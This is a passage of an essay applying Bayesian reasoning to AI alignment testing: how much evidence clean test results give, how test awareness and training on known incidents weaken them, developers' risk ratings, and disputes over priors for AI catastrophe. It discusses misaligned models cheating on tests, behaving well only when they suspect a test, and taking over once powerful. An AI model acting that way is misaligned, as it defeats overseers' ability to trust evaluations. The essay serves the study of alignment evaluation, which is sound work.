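| 5 | 4.63 | 1.39 | 86% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.26 | 1.78 | 99.4% | 46% |
| 25 | 23.15 | 2.95 | over 99.9999% | 66% |

The first few tests practically rule out the careless type of misaligned model. After that, each clean result adds only 0.08 bits of evidence for alignment, the same amount a clean result adds when a misaligned model passes 90% of the time.

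Counting individual runs gives even more extreme results. If aligned models cheated in 1% of runs and misaligned ones in 30%, a clean run would provide 0.5 bits of evidence for alignment and a cheat 4.9 bits against it. One cheat in 125 runs would then add up to 57 bits in favour of alignment, twice as much evidence as Turing had from his three messages. Nobody should believe that 125 runs of an AI agent on ordinary tasks provide that much evidence.

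Training can also make tests dependent on one another. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the company's largest improvements were on tests resembling a known security incident, while comparable misbehaviour still occurred in more realistic environments. If a developer trains a model to avoid repeating one incident, five tests based on that incident are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model might still recognise a private test as a test.

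Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to doubt that the company's models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely and has gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way the models were actually trained, and Anthropic's alignment tests. The report calls such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds, "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and "very unlikely" overall.

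The combined weight of the four reasons depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each judgement starts from 50%. (These numbers are invented too.) The reasons then change the log-odds of hidden misalignment by −2, −0.9, −0.9 and −2 bits. If they are independent, the total is −5.8 bits, which gives a probability of 1.8%. If they all rest on the same observations, the probability stays at about 20%. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This could weaken at least two of the reasons at once, since experience with earlier models presumably also came partly from tests.

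mkatavic suggests introducing a new set of tests with each generation of models, not directly linked to the old set, and running it on older models as well. The older models' results would show whether the new tests catch misbehaviour that people already know about. Developers could go further and deliberately train misaligned models to estimate the denominator of the Bayes factor. If 18 out of 20 such models passed a test, evaluators would know to treat a pass as very weak evidence. Such models might be worse at hiding than one that became misaligned by accident in a long training run, so even this estimate could be too low.

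Developers reach their overall ratings by judgement. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, despite the much better sandbox result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the process: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees with this rating. Anthropic was sensible not to let a 4.3-bit fall in one rate cancel out the incidents, since a clean result may be weak evidence.

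### No agreed starting number

Every update in these examples started from an assumed probability, usually 20%. A 2026 LessWrong essay argues that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical starting probability, meaning no number that all ideal reasoners with the same evidence would have to accept.

A critic replied with the example of an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever struck, whose inhabitants see a moon-sized one heading straight for them. The critic argued that they shouldn't call their chance of extinction unknowable just because it has never happened before.

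The essayist agreed about the meteor but thought AI was different. The aliens already understand gravity and collisions from watching other objects, so they only have to measure the values to use in a theory they all accept. People who disagree about AI dispute the theory itself. One person expects AI systems to behave well until they are powerful enough to take over, and another expects institutions to keep AI safe. If both theories predict everything seen so far equally well, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and neither person's estimate changes.

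The critic thought strong evidence is common. Arguments about AI doom rely on theories about algorithms, economics and politics, which people can check against the world. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count the disasters. The essayist answered that unlimited computing power doesn't supply evidence that distinguishes between theories, and that a reasoner who doesn't know the true laws of the world wouldn't know which civilisations to simulate. Someone would also have to decide which simulated futures counted as doom.

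Different starting numbers alone are a less serious obstacle than the essay suggests. If one person gives alignment a 1% chance and another gives it 80%, they are 8.6 bits apart in log-odds. They will stay that far apart if they agree on every Bayes factor, but their probabilities can still converge. Fifteen bits of evidence in favour of alignment would take the pessimist to 99.7% and the optimist to 99.999%.

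The essay's stronger argument is that people can also disagree about the direction of the update. In the invented test, someone who thinks misaligned models pass half the time gains 0.93 bits of confidence from a clean result, while someone who thinks they pass 99% of the time loses 0.06 bits. A series of clean results would push the two people further apart, however carefully each reasoned.

The essayist's argument describes the dispute over current safety tests well, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit on what tests can show, because theories about AI seldom predict exactly the same results. If models behave well only because they suspect a test, they should behave worse when they don't suspect one, and better tests could check whether they do. The essayist allows that theories differ in how accurately they predict some details, but expects successful theories to incorporate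 parts of one another until they fit the evidence equally well. That can happen, but a theory that needs a new part after every result should lose some credibility each time.

The essayist proposes that both sides agree in advance on warning signs that would move them in the same direction. But even one of the best questions about such signs in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would have narrowed the gap between opponents only slightly.

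### Counting the ways to survive

Someone who lacks a starting number can also build one from smaller judgements. In 2025 the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimated P(doom), here the chance that AI destroys humanity, by considering four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. Extremely powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with dangerous goals.

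Doom requires all four ways of avoiding it to fail, so P(doom) is the product of their probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 65.6%, which is 4.8 bits higher in log-odds.

The calculation makes it easier for two people to find where they disagree, because they can compare their four numbers, but they still have to estimate those numbers themselves. The result also depends on how finely one divides the list. Someone who added a fifth way to survive and, out of habit, gave it a 50% chance of failing would halve P(doom) without having learned anything. Carlsmith had noticed the same danger in his chain of premises. Marco Grossi disputed models of this kind in the 2025 exchange with the three philosophers.

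Safety tests mainly provide evidence about the last two ways to survive, so only part of any update carries over to P(doom). Suppose a result is worth one bit in favour of AI having safe goals, even for future systems, and doesn't change the other three probabilities. It would lower the first person's P(doom) from 6.25% to 4.2% (0.6 bits) and the second person's from 65.6% to 59.6% (0.4 bits). A clean result from a model that suspected it was being tested, worth 0.08 bits, would lower them only to 6.1% and 65.2%.
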